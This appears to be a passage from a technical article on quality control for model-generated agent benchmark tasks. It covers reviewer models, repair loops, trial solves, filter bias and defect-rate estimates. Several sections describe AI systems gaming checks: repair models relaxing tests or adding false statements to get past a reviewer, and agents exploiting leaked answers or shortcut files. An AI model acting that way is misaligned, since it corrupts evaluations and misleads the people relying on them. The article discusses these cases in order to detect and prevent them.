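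They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

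The models in these experiments are now old, and judging an answer is simpler than reviewing a task package. But a task review includes judging answers, and the experiments provide no evidence that newer models avoid shared errors.

### Do models favour their own family?

Self-preference is a different problem, in which a judge scores its own output higher than the output deserves. It is hard to measure because the judge's output may actually be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's and may always be correct.

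Recent results conflict. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model tested as a judge of text about images favoured its own output. Within the Qwen family, nine of 12 comparisons between different models also suggested favouritism. The Qwen result is weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a paper on panels of judges, cites earlier work that found same-family preference in scoring with rubrics.

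By contrast, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers and subtracted the preferences that judges from other families shared. The remaining family effects were at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, and none was distinguishable from chance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports no detectable scoring advantage for a model's own text.

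There is stronger evidence for shared errors than for favouritism, and shared errors are probably the greater danger in task review. A pipeline can hide which model wrote a task, but this won't help a reviewer catch errors that it shares with the generator.

### A reviewer from another family

Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSage-MT*, used a reviewer from a different model family for a benchmark of 240 conversations about time series, such as energy use or hospital measurements. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the conversations. Programs ran 46 deterministic checks, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed each task for the four faults that the researchers had seen most often at this stage:

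| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Factual drift | A claim contradicts the program's output or knowledge of the subject |
| Test-set leakage | The conversation reveals hidden values or details of the split |
| Training-data memorisation | The task copies a well-known published analysis |
| Dependence on scripted replies | A user's question makes sense only if the agent has given the expected earlier answer |

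The last fault occurs only in conversations. If the user says "use the model you recommended", but the agent under test recommended a different one, the rest of the conversation may no longer make sense.

The prompt tells the reviewer to be "adversarial and precise", to cite a turn, field or quotation for every failure, and to reject tasks only for critical defects. It also explains that the evaluator may have access to hidden answers. These rules should prevent some false alarms. If a task fails on any of the four points, the generator rewrites it, and the new version goes back to the deterministic checks. A human reviewer must also approve each task, and programs then repeat the audit.

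The list of faults shows that the extra review was useful, but not that it was useful because the model family changed. To show that, the researchers would have to give Claude and GPT reviewers the same tasks and compare both with human judgements. GPT-5.4 also judges the quality of solvers' analyses and decisions in the finished benchmark. If it gets a concept wrong, it might approve a flawed task and later give a poor answer a high score. This risk is limited because programs calculate the numerical answers and do most of the scoring.

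### A critic that looks for counterexamples

Liu and colleagues gave one of their reviewers a narrower job. Their benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change to the instruction, environment or tools means it should refuse or ask for clarification in the other. For example, the second task might leave out information the agent needs.

A program can carry out the reference actions to verify that the first task is possible. Showing that acting would be wrong in the second task is much harder, because the author may have overlooked a legitimate way to proceed. Liu and colleagues therefore use a critic from another model family to search for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should abstain. A second reviewer, also from another model family, scores the task against a list of criteria, and programs check the task's structure.

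Three people separately reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94, 96 and 98 of them as well designed. These are good results for a fully automated pipeline, but they measure all its checks together, so they don't show how many defects the critic found that the other checks would have missed.

Another advantage of asking for a counterexample is that a program can sometimes test it, in which case nobody has to rely on the critic's confidence. For defect (d) in the clinic task, the critic could supply two submissions that predict attendance for every patient but rank the patients in opposite orders. If the evaluator scores both at 90%, this proves that it ignores the ranking. If the evaluator cannot read the risk scores at all, it also fails to match the instruction.

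A failed search is much weaker evidence, since the critic may simply have overlooked a counterexample.

### What voting can add

Developers can also ask several reviewers and combine their verdicts. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of defective tasks and rejects 20% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. With three reviewers, the result depends heavily on how many objections it takes to reject a task:

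| Objections needed | Defective tasks accepted | Sound tasks rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 2.7% | 48.8% |
| Two | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Three | 65.7% | 0.8% |

A majority vote accepts fewer defective tasks and rejects fewer sound ones than a single reviewer does, though it still accepts more than a fifth of the defective tasks. Rejecting a task after one objection catches nearly all the defective tasks but discards almost half the sound ones. If the reviewers always make the same errors, every rule accepts 30% of defective tasks and rejects 20% of sound ones, just as a single reviewer does.

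Real panels are somewhere in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on about 1,000 labelled classification items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of effectively independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6 (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and no voting rule can correct those errors.

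These were classification items, so the exact figures may not apply to task reviews. But BenchGuard's five models also tended to miss the same issues, so adding a different kind of evidence, such as a program's output or a human judgement, is likely to help more than adding a sixth similar reviewer.

### More than half of one dataset had failed before

Repair can recover many tasks that first fail validation. *FACET*, the pipeline that builds command-line tasks around a working container, sent 7,446 candidates to its final validation, and 2,856 passed at first. Repair recovered another 3,222, so 53% of the 6,078 accepted tasks had once failed.

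This doesn't mean that 53% are defective. The validation runs the evaluator on an untouched environment and on the reference solution, so its results are much more repeatable than a language model's review. When a script crashes because a file is missing, adding it is a real repair, and a passing run is good evidence that the repair worked.

But a repair can also satisfy such a check by weakening the task. If the reference solution fails a test, the repairing model could get a pass by correcting the solution or by relaxing the test. In a comparison of ways to generate tasks, *FACET* checked for weak evaluators by giving them incomplete solutions. It ran this check on 95 of 96 tasks whose parts a model had written all at once, and nine evaluators accepted an incomplete solution. It ran the check on only seven of the 99 tasks generated in the pipeline's usual order, so the experiment provides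 little evidence about weak evaluators in those tasks.

### How repeated reviews let a defect through

The risk is greater when a language model decides whether a repair worked. Suppose that no repair ever fixes a defect, that each review misses it with probability 0.3, and that the reviews are independent. The pipeline allows three reviews and accepts the task the first time it passes. The probability that all three reviews catch the defect is 0.7³, so the probability that the task gets through is

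1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66%.

A single review would let a faulty task through 30% of the time. The repair loop has the same effect as a panel in which one approval is enough, even if two reviewers object, so the probability rises to 83% with five reviews.

The independence assumption matters because if the reviewer always misses the same 30% of defects and always catches the rest, further reviews won't let any more through. Independent errors make a panel more reliable if one objection is enough to reject a task, but in a repair loop they give a defect more chances to pass review. Developers therefore need to know both how often the reviewer is wrong and how often it changes its verdict.

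The probability of a miss could also rise with each attempt, because the repairing model receives the reviewer's objections. For defect (d), it might add a false statement that the metric rewards a good ranking, without changing the accuracy calculation. The instruction and evaluator would still conflict, but a reviewer that did not check the calculation might accept the task.

### When repair improves the result

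One could object that a calculation in which repair never works is too pessimistic, since repair is meant to remove defects. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 candidate tasks are defective. Each review misses a defect with probability 0.3, independently of other reviews, and always accepts sound tasks. Repairs don't create new defects, and the pipeline discards a task after its third rejection.

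| Policy | Tasks accepted | Defective tasks accepted | Defective share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discard after the first rejection | 720 | 120 | 16.7% |
| Repair, with no chance of success | 863 | 263 | 30.5% |
| Repair, with a 50% chance of success | 966 | 177 | 18.3% |
| Repair, with an 80% chance of success | 995 | 139 | 14.0% |

At an 80% success rate, repair adds far more sound tasks than defective ones. The accepted set contains 19 more defective tasks than it would under the discard policy, but defective tasks make up a smaller share of it. In this example, repair must succeed at least 60% of the time to keep that share from rising. That threshold depends on how many candidates are defective at the start and how often the reviewer misses a defect.

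Repair also allows sound tasks to be reviewed again after a mistaken rejection. If each review independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a sound task, discarding tasks after one rejection would lose 20% of the sound ones. Allowing up to three reviews would lose only 0.8%, provided that the unnecessary repairs don't damage the tasks.

To find out whether repair helps, developers need to measure defects separately in tasks that passed without repair and tasks that passed only after it. They can't tell from the total number of accepted tasks, because that number rises under every repair policy in the table.

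### Making repair safer

The first safeguard is to repeat every check after a repair, as both SKT and *FACET* do. If a task's environment fails, *FACET* also gives the repairing model the original specification, which is meant to stop it from removing requirements to make the container build. Rechecking everything catches new defects that the checks can detect, but it doesn't stop a noisy reviewer from eventually missing an old one.

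Both pipelines also limit the number of attempts, which reduces that risk. But a reviewer like the one in the retry calculation would still accept an unrepaired defect within two reviews 51% of the time, so a limit alone is not enough.

The pipeline should keep the verdicts from earlier reviews. Suppose 40% of candidates are defective, and the reviewer misses 30% of defective tasks and rejects 20% of sound ones. A task that passes its first review has a 20% chance of being defective. A task that passes only after two rejections, with repairs that changed nothing important, has about a 75% chance. A pipeline that records only "accepted" cannot distinguish these two tasks. The second would be better sent to a person for review.

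Another safeguard is a final reviewer that has not seen the earlier objections and repairs. A reviewer that sees them can more easily check whether a particular problem is gone, and Liu and colleagues show their rubric reviewer the previous failed attempts. But a reviewer that sees them may also concentrate on those problems and overlook others. If the final reviewer also misses 30% of defects, independently of the earlier reviews, the 66% in the retry calculation falls to about 20%. The real reduction will probably be smaller, because the defects that reach this reviewer are often hard for models to detect.

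A rejection by the final reviewer should normally end the process. If the pipeline repairs the task and submits it to the same reviewer again, the final review becomes part of the retry loop. Kong and colleagues regenerate tasks that fail their last check, but this check mainly repeats deterministic tests, and the tasks also need human approval.

In a repair loop, turning a reviewer's finding into a deterministic check also guards against later reviewers missing the same error. In the clinic task, the new check could reverse a good ranking and require the score to fall. The task could not pass until someone had corrected the metric, even if a later reviewer overlooked the error.

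## Trial solves by agents

The model that writes a reference solution also has access to the hidden parts of the task. In a trial solve, an agent gets only what a real solver would, so the attempt tests whether the instruction and data are enough. Most pipelines run this expensive step only after the static checks have passed.

### What an attempt reveals

A successful run shows that a solver can reach a passing score from the public materials, but not whether it used a leak such as the clinic's check-in time. Developers therefore need to read successful runs too. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of strong agents on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code of published research papers. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as a result the agent could read from an existing file without running the code. Weaker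 agents had not got far enough to reveal these problems.

An agent may fail because the task is impossible or just hard, because it was unlucky, or because the evaluator rejected a good answer. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the user. The result also depends on the program that connects the model to its tools. On a repaired version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with Codex CLI and 51% with CORE-Agent. Trials with CORE-Agent alone would have cast doubt on many sound tasks.

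Repeated attempts also show how much the scores vary. If every attempt gets the same score, the task can't distinguish between solvers and is useless for reinforcement learning methods that learn from differences between attempts. Identical high scores suggest an easy task or a leak, and identical zeros suggest a broken task or a very hard one. Most developers want a mixture of successes and failures, although an unstable evaluator can also produce this mixture.

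### Execution and debugging without a review

Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, check each task by running it and describe no semantic review. GPT-5 proposes machine learning topics and tasks, picks datasets from Hugging Face, and writes a baseline program and an evaluator for each task. A GPT-5 agent then attempts the task. If the run produces an error, the pipeline randomly either gives the model the error message or has it rewrite the files from scratch. It drops the task after a fixed number of failed rounds. The pipeline produced 500 tasks from 1,000 topics.

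This loop finds crashes but can miss leaked answers. In a randomly chosen task shown in the paper's appendix, the agent must answer questions and identify the sentences that support its answers. The evaluator takes the correct answers from the dataset's public validation split, and the baseline program given to the agent loads the questions from the same split. An agent could change a few lines of that program to copy the answers too and get a perfect score.

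The task also conflicts with the prompt that produced it. The prompt limits tasks to 30 minutes of running time, but the task description gives an expected training time of three to five hours. A reviewer that compared the files would have a good chance of finding both problems. One example can't establish how common these problems are, but since this one was chosen at random, they are probably not rare.

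Cai and Behl trained two small models on the tasks, and the models' overall scores on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine learning tasks, rose by 9% and 12%. This is weak evidence that the tasks are sound, because an agent can learn to edit files and submit results in the right format from a leaky task, and the generated tasks share their format with MLGym. Cai and Behl also did not test the debugging loop separately from the rest of the pipeline.

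### Five attempts at each task

SKT, the pipeline for tasks that require agent skills, checks a task's difficulty by having an agent attempt it five times. If three or more attempts earn full credit, SKT sends the task back as too easy. The agent has the skill files and runs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model than the one that writes the tasks.

Five attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that SKT sends the task back is

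10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

and the probability that no attempt succeeds is (1 − p)⁵.

| True success rate | SKT sends the task back | No attempt succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.03% |

The rule catches most very easy tasks, but it also sends back about one in six tasks that the solver would fail 70% of the time. Repeated repair weakens the rule, as it does semantic review. A task that the solver completes 80% of the time has a 6% chance of passing the rule in one round, but a 16% chance of passing within three rounds if the repairs don't make it harder.

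There is no minimum success rate, so a task that agents fail in all five attempts still passes. Rejecting such tasks would be a mistake too, because it would discard a third of tasks with a success rate of 0.2. If one task in twenty were impossible and all the others had a success rate of 0.2, only 14% of the tasks left unsolved after five attempts would be impossible.

Repeated failure is stronger evidence that a task is flawed when the agent has made more attempts. *Endless Terminals* has OpenAI's o3 attempt each task 16 times and discards any task it never solves. This filter would discard only 3% of tasks that o3 solves on 20% of attempts, but 44% of those it solves on 5% of attempts. It therefore still removes many of the hardest sound tasks.

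Counting only attempts that earn full credit also suits some tasks better than others. In the repaired clinic task, even the best model might reach an AUC of only 0.75. No attempt would then earn full credit, so the task would never count as too easy under SKT's rule. Before applying the rule, the developers would have to choose a score that counts as a success, for instance by comparing a strong model with the single-column baselines.

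### With and without the skills

In SKT's paired test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also writes the tasks, attempts each task once with the skills and once without them, with everything else unchanged. The task passes if the score with the skills, r⁺, is higher than the score without them:

r⁺ > r⁻.

If the agent earns full marks without the skills even once, it evidently didn't need them, unless it guessed. If it succeeds with the skills and fails without them in one pair of runs, that is much weaker evidence that they help. Even if the skills are useless, an agent that earns full marks half the time and zero otherwise will produce this result in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. With three rounds of repair and retesting, the chance of seeing it at least once is 58%.

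The test can also miss a real benefit. If the skills raise the success rate from 0.3 to 0.7, the task passes only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The pipeline could instead run the task five times in each condition and require at least two more successes with the skills than without them. The task would then pass 17% of the time with the useless skills and 65% with the useful ones, but the test would take five times as many runs.

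A pass is some evidence that the task is solvable, because r⁺ has to be above zero. It doesn't show which skill helped, because Tan and colleagues test each set of skills as a whole. Of their 4,000 tasks, 2,480 have two or three skills, and any of these tasks may include a skill that contributes nothing.

*CLI-Universe* uses a similar pair of attempts to select tasks that are hard but possible. It keeps a task only if an attempt without an internal hint fails and an attempt with the hint succeeds. This rule could favour tasks with incomplete instructions. If the instruction omits a file name that the evaluator requires and the hint contains it, the first attempt fails, the second succeeds, and the pipeline keeps the task because of the omission. To prevent this, a reviewer should check that hints contain only advice on how to solve the task, not additional requirements.

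### Using the attempts to test the evaluator

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, use trial solves to test the evaluator as well as the task. Their pipeline, WildAWM, generates tasks on a simulated personal computer that require agents to combine websites, the command line and other software services. Agents make six attempts at each task, three of them with a hint. The pipeline draws the agents from 18 combinations of three models and six agent programs, so a weakness in one program is less likely to get a task rejected.

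At least one attempt must succeed. If all three attempts without the hint succeed, the task goes back as too easy. This rule is more lenient than SKT's because, if each attempt has a success rate of 0.8, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

After each attempt, one language-model judge reads the record of the run, and another inspects the computer's files and data. If either judge disagrees with the evaluator on any of the six attempts, the generator has to revise the evaluator. The pipeline also tells the inspecting judge that its verdict was wrong and asks it to investigate again. If the judge then changes its verdict, the task fails this check.

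Tasks needed an average of 1.16 revisions to fix solvability problems and 1.09 because the judges and the evaluator disagreed. The deterministic check that the evaluator rejects an untouched computer led to only 0.05 revisions per task, so the trials found many problems that this check could not.

A task with missing information could pass this check too, because a success with hints is enough. However, the researchers later tried the tasks with 24 combinations of models and agent programs, apparently without hints, and each task was solved by at least one combination.

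They also removed one check at a time and trained a small model on the resulting tasks. Its average over four benchmarks fell from 31.9 to 29.3 without the solvability check, to 26.4 without the difficulty check, and to 22.6 without the agreement check. One of the four benchmarks contains tasks from the full pipeline, which gives the full pipeline an advantage. On the other three, the average fell from 35.3 to 33.7, 32.6 and 28.8 respectively, compared with 29.5 before any training. Scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, so a difference of one or two points may be noise. Without the agreement check, training did not raise the average on these three benchmarks, which suggests that an unreliable evaluator does more harm than a few impossible tasks.

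### Reading failed runs in SWE-Bench Pro

Tasks that strong models keep failing are a good place to look for defects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 software repair tasks that o3 did not consistently solve and found material problems in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit concentrated on failures.

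*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited the 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) by both reading and running them. Each task asks an agent to change a real software project, and hidden tests grade the result. The best models solved about 23% of the tasks when the benchmark was introduced.

First, a language-model agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This step flagged 161 tasks. Four combinations of models and agent programs then attempted every task, and a model judge read the runs to decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This second step flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had not, for a total of 200.

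The small overlap of 15 tasks makes sense because failed runs and reading can reveal different defects. A failed run can expose a test that rejects good work, but not a test that is too weak or an instruction that gives away the solution, because those defects help agents pass. Reading can find those defects, but it can miss requirements that become apparent only when a reasonable solution violates them. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. Two agents followed the instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the reference solution removed the ending, which the instruction didn't mention.

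*Meta-Task* (2026) generates command-line tasks and reviews agents' runs on them instead of the task files, because a judge that sees only the files raises false alarms and misses problems. The SWE-Bench Pro figures support reviewing both runs and files, since failed runs alone would have revealed only 54 of the 200 flagged tasks.

Software engineers then checked every flag. Of the 200 tasks, the team repaired 68, discarded 89, and left 43 unchanged. The team eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks, 157 of them from this group. Neither audit had flagged the other 323, which the team edited in a final review of the whole benchmark. That review changed 340 tasks, including 17 that the audits had flagged.

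About two thirds of the final review's edits changed only grading files. Many of these made the evaluator run only the relevant tests, because running a project's entire test suite had caused timeouts and memory failures. Another 94 edits added a requirement to the instruction that the tests already enforced. The figure of 480 therefore overstates how many tasks gave wrong scores, but the 94 additions suggest that the audits missed real gaps. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the original tasks are broken.

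Running the tasks with agents also exposed a grading fault that the reference solution could not reveal. Some agents correctly updated a configuration file that the evaluator also had to change. The evaluator then could not apply its change, so it marked the submission as failed. This fault caused 44 failed runs across two models, and none after it was repaired.

The engineers also ran trial solves with people. Whenever they repaired an instruction after a flag, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the final set, and at least one leading system solved every task.

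### Ranking the model that filtered the tasks

Developers also use trial solves to decide which tasks stay in a benchmark, and this can distort a later ranking that includes the model used for the trials. Suppose models A and B can each solve 50 of 100 tasks, including 25 that both can solve. If the developers remove every task that A solves to make the benchmark harder, A scores 0% on the remaining tasks and B scores 50%. If they keep only the tasks that A solves to ensure that every task is solvable, A scores 100% and B still scores 50%.

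SKT contains both kinds of filter. The difficulty gate puts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a disadvantage, and the paired test favours tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro can earn some credit. Tan and colleagues also used the pipeline to build a benchmark, SkillEval, so it would be a poor basis for ranking either model against others.

This problem is older than generated agent tasks. Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtering questions against one model changed how the other models ranked and could be unfairly hard on models built from the same pretrained base. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such filtering can remove whole skills that the task requires because the filtering model already has them.

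Developers often use several models and fresh runs, which reduces the bias. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much bias remains when a benchmark keeps only the tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve. One model's result affects whether a task is kept only when the rest of the panel is at the threshold. In that case, the benchmark keeps the task if the model fails it and drops the task if the model solves it. So if the same answers are used for both filtering and ranking, being on the panel can never raise a model's score compared with having an outside model take its place.

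On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, this penalty averaged 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. The penalty was smaller when the panel voted on answers to one version of the prompts and Li scored the models on fresh answers to another version, but members of an eight-model panel still lost 1.24 points. If half of an eight-model panel came from one model line, other models from that line also lost about 0.66 points compared with their scores under a more varied panel.

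A few points can change the order of models with similar scores, but they rarely matter when models are far apart. Li found 36 clear reversals on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from an older benchmark, MMLU. In each case, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, a model line that had four of the eight votes. MMLU-Pro's developers also reviewed the questions after the vote, so the vote may not explain all of these reversals.

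How much of a filter's bias remains in fresh runs depends on whether a model keeps failing the same tasks. Dan and colleagues ran each combination of three models and three agent programs once per task. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, and the model and agent program together explained about 3%. The remaining 65% combines luck with the tendency of particular models to do well on particular tasks. When the models run again, the part of the filter's effect due to luck disappears, but the part due to that tendency remains.

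The same researchers selected a Hard split of 51 tasks from those that at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. A penalty of a few points would not easily explain that gap. Still, if the runs used to select the tasks also count in the ranking, the families that took part are at a disadvantage against any that did not.

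Li recommends that developers name the models on the panel, publish the voting rule and the result for each task, and report results for those models and related models separately. Developers can also filter tasks with models they don't plan to rank. If no agent solves a task, they can have someone read it and discard it only if it has a defect.

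## How many defects survive the combined checks

Users of a benchmark see only the tasks that passed every check, and some of those will still be defective. How many depends on the share of candidate tasks that were defective, the share of defective tasks that each check catches, and the share of sound tasks that each check discards. Developers rarely publish all three figures.

### Two checks on 1,000 tasks

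Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 candidate tasks are defective. Deterministic tests catch 60% of the defective tasks and reject no sound ones. A language-model reviewer then catches 70% of the remaining defective tasks, but also rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| Stage | Defective | Sound | Defective share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 300 | 700 | 30.0% |
| After the programs | 120 | 700 | 14.6% |
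| After the reviewer | 36 | 630 | 5.4% |

In general, let d be the defective share at the start, t₁ and t₂ the two detection rates, and f₁ and f₂ the two false-rejection rates. The defective share after both checks is

d(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) / [d(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) + (1 − d)(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)].

The ratio of defective to sound tasks is easier to work with, because each check simply multiplies it by

(1 − t) / (1 − f).

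The example starts with 300 defective tasks and 700 sound ones, a ratio of 0.43. Passing the deterministic tests multiplies this ratio by 0.4, and passing the language-model review multiplies it by 0.3/0.9. The resulting ratio is 0.057, or 36 defective tasks to 630 sound ones.

A check improves the benchmark only if it rejects defective tasks at a higher rate than sound ones. Some filters reject sound tasks at a higher rate. Suppose 10% of candidates are impossible because they are broken, and a developer who wants hard tasks drops every task that a strong model can solve. If this removes 70% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones, the ratio of broken to sound tasks rises by a factor of about 3.3 (1/0.3), and the broken share rises from 10% to 27%.

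The quality of the generator matters as much as the checks. With the same programs and reviewer, 1.5% of the accepted tasks are defective if 10% of the generated tasks were, and 16.7% are if 60% were. False rejections have less effect on the final share, which would be 4.9% instead of 5.4% without them. Their main effect is that the reviewer discards 70 sound tasks.

### What the reviewer catches after the programs

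The 70% in the example is the reviewer's detection rate on defective tasks that the programs missed. A developer who tests a reviewer on a mixed collection of defects measures its detection rate on all of them, including those the programs catch. Suppose the reviewer catches 210 of all 300 defective tasks, which is also 70%. Those 210 could be 162 of the 180 that the programs catch and only 48 of the 120 that they miss. The reviewer's detection rate on the missed tasks would then be 40%, so 72 defective tasks would survive and make up 10.3% of the accepted set.

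The same 210 detections could produce an even wider range of results. If the reviewer catches all 180 tasks that the programs catch, it finds 30 of the others, and the final share is 12.5%. If it catches all 120 that the programs missed, no defective task survives. Programs and reviewers check for different faults, which should reduce the overlap. A second language model will usually add less than its overall detection rate suggests, since models tend to make the same errors. The safest way to measure how much a reviewer adds is to test it on defective tasks that have already passed the programs.

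Repair attempts also change the figures. In the earlier retry calculation, a defect that no repair fixes had a 66% chance of passing within three reviews, so a reviewer that detects 70% of defects in each review stops only 34% of such tasks.

Tasks with several defects, such as the original clinic task, complicate the count further. If a reviewer finds each of two defects with probability 0.7, independently, it finds at least one and rejects the task 91% of the time. A pipeline that discards rejected tasks would let only 9% through. But if the pipeline repairs only the defects the reviewer found and then accepts the task, 51% of two-defect tasks will still contain at least one defect.

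### An audit of accepted and rejected tasks

Filling in the formula with real figures requires examining rejected tasks as well as accepted ones. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which an agent has to call online tools. Its generator first calls real tools and records the outputs, then writes a question whose answer is in those outputs. In one task, the agent has to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The generator had already looked up both dates, so the answer key comes from real tool outputs.

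A model judge then read 9,275 candidates and accepted 5,144. It rejected a task if the answer was hard to check, if more than one answer was correct, if the outputs were unreadable, if the request was unrealistic, or if the stated difficulty was wrong. In a blind audit of 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks, people found 78% of the accepted tasks and 38% of the rejected ones sound. Applying these percentages to the full set gives approximate totals:

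| | Accepted | Rejected | All candidates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 4,012 | 1,570 | 5,582 |
| Defective | 1,132 | 2,561 | 3,693 |

On these figures, 40% of the candidates were defective. The judge caught 69% of them but also discarded 28% of the sound tasks. Of the tasks it accepted, 22% were still defective. The dataset cost about $47,000 to generate, which is $9 per accepted task, or nearly $12 per accepted task that was sound.

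The estimate is rough because it depends on 11 defective tasks among 50. The 95% confidence interval for the defective share of accepted tasks runs from about 13% to 35%. Some of the defective tasks may still be usable, since an unrealistic question can have a correct answer. But the result shows that taking answers from real runs doesn't guarantee a sound task. For instance, a weather service may have returned 14 degrees, but the question doesn't specify the day.

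Adding a second judge with the same error rates would reduce the defective share to about 11% and discard another 1,100 sound tasks, if its errors were independent of the first judge's.

These defects may have limited scores on the 200 tasks that Lu and colleagues held out for testing. With 16 attempts per task, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and the small model that the researchers had trained each solved between 53% and 57% of the tasks at least once. Lu and colleagues attribute the small model's limit to its size, but Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, also reached only 57%. The simulator that replaces the live tools could also have limited the scores, because it returns an error when a call differs too much from the recorded ones.

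### Evaluators that run but give wrong scores

Lv and colleagues tested the parts of VERIGEN, their pipeline for desktop tasks, by removing one at a time and measuring how many of the generated evaluators could run.

| Part removed | Evaluators that run |
|---|---:|
| None | 94.5% |
| Rule validator | 86.2% |
| Repair agent | 78.1% |
| Language-model judge | 62.3% |

Removing the language-model judge lowered the execution rate by 32.2 percentage points, and removing the rule validator lowered it by 8.3. The first drop is about four times the second, but only in a measure of whether evaluators run, so it doesn't show how much semantic review and fixed rules matter overall. A program can find every evaluator that doesn't run by running it, so the judge probably helped because its objections led to repairs. The main reason to use a judge is to catch misleading instructions and wrong scoring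 rules, and the experiment did not measure how many of these it caught.

A separate audit tested whether the evaluators were right. Experts inspected 160 attempts by agents, ten for each application, and compared their own verdicts with the evaluators'. The two agreed on 82.5%. The counts of each kind of error are more informative:

| | Desktop applications | Scientific software |
|---|---:|---:|
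| Attempts that the experts judged successful | 82 | 35 |
| Of these, the evaluator failed | 13 | 4 |
| Attempts that the experts judged unsuccessful | 18 | 25 |
| Of these, the evaluator passed | 9 | 2 |

For desktop applications, the evaluators passed half of the unsuccessful attempts. They agreed with the experts 78% of the time, but an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed 82% of the time, because most attempts succeeded. With only 18 unsuccessful attempts, the error rate is imprecise, but an evaluator can clearly agree with experts often while detecting few failures.

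If each attempt was at a different task and the experts were right, at least 28 of the 160 tasks, or 17.5%, had a faulty evaluator. The true share is probably higher, since an evaluator that scored one attempt correctly could still score another incorrectly.

Lv and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about half of 300 generated tasks, while a much weaker model passed about 13%. They take this as a sign that evaluator errors do not explain most failures. The gap shows that the scores depend on ability, but it is little help in determining why Sonnet failed the other half. Some of Sonnet's passes may also be errors like the nine in the table.

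### Counting rejections

Some developers report how many tasks each filter removed. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents that operate a computer. One agent writes scripts that set up a starting state and a finished state, and another writes the evaluator without seeing those scripts. Programs then check that both setup scripts run, that the evaluator gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and that its code contains no forbidden patterns, such as awarding points just because a file exists.

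Models from different families then vote on each task that meets these conditions. The vote rejected about 3,100 tasks. Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task. The evaluator and a model that looks at the final screen both score every attempt. If their scores differ too much, the evaluator goes back for revision. This stage rejected another 1,278 tasks, which left 32,112.

The vote rejected about 8.5% of the tasks it received, and the trial solves rejected 3.8% of the rest. Some of these tasks may not have been defective. The vote also rejected tasks on which the models kept disagreeing, and the trial solves rejected tasks that Sonnet could not solve or solved too easily.

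Even if the vote rejected only defective tasks, the counts don't determine how many defects it missed. If it caught 70% of the defective tasks, 12% of the tasks it received were defective, and so were 4% of those it accepted. If it caught only 30%, those shares were 28% and 22%. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that few of the tasks were defective or that the filter missed most of the defects.

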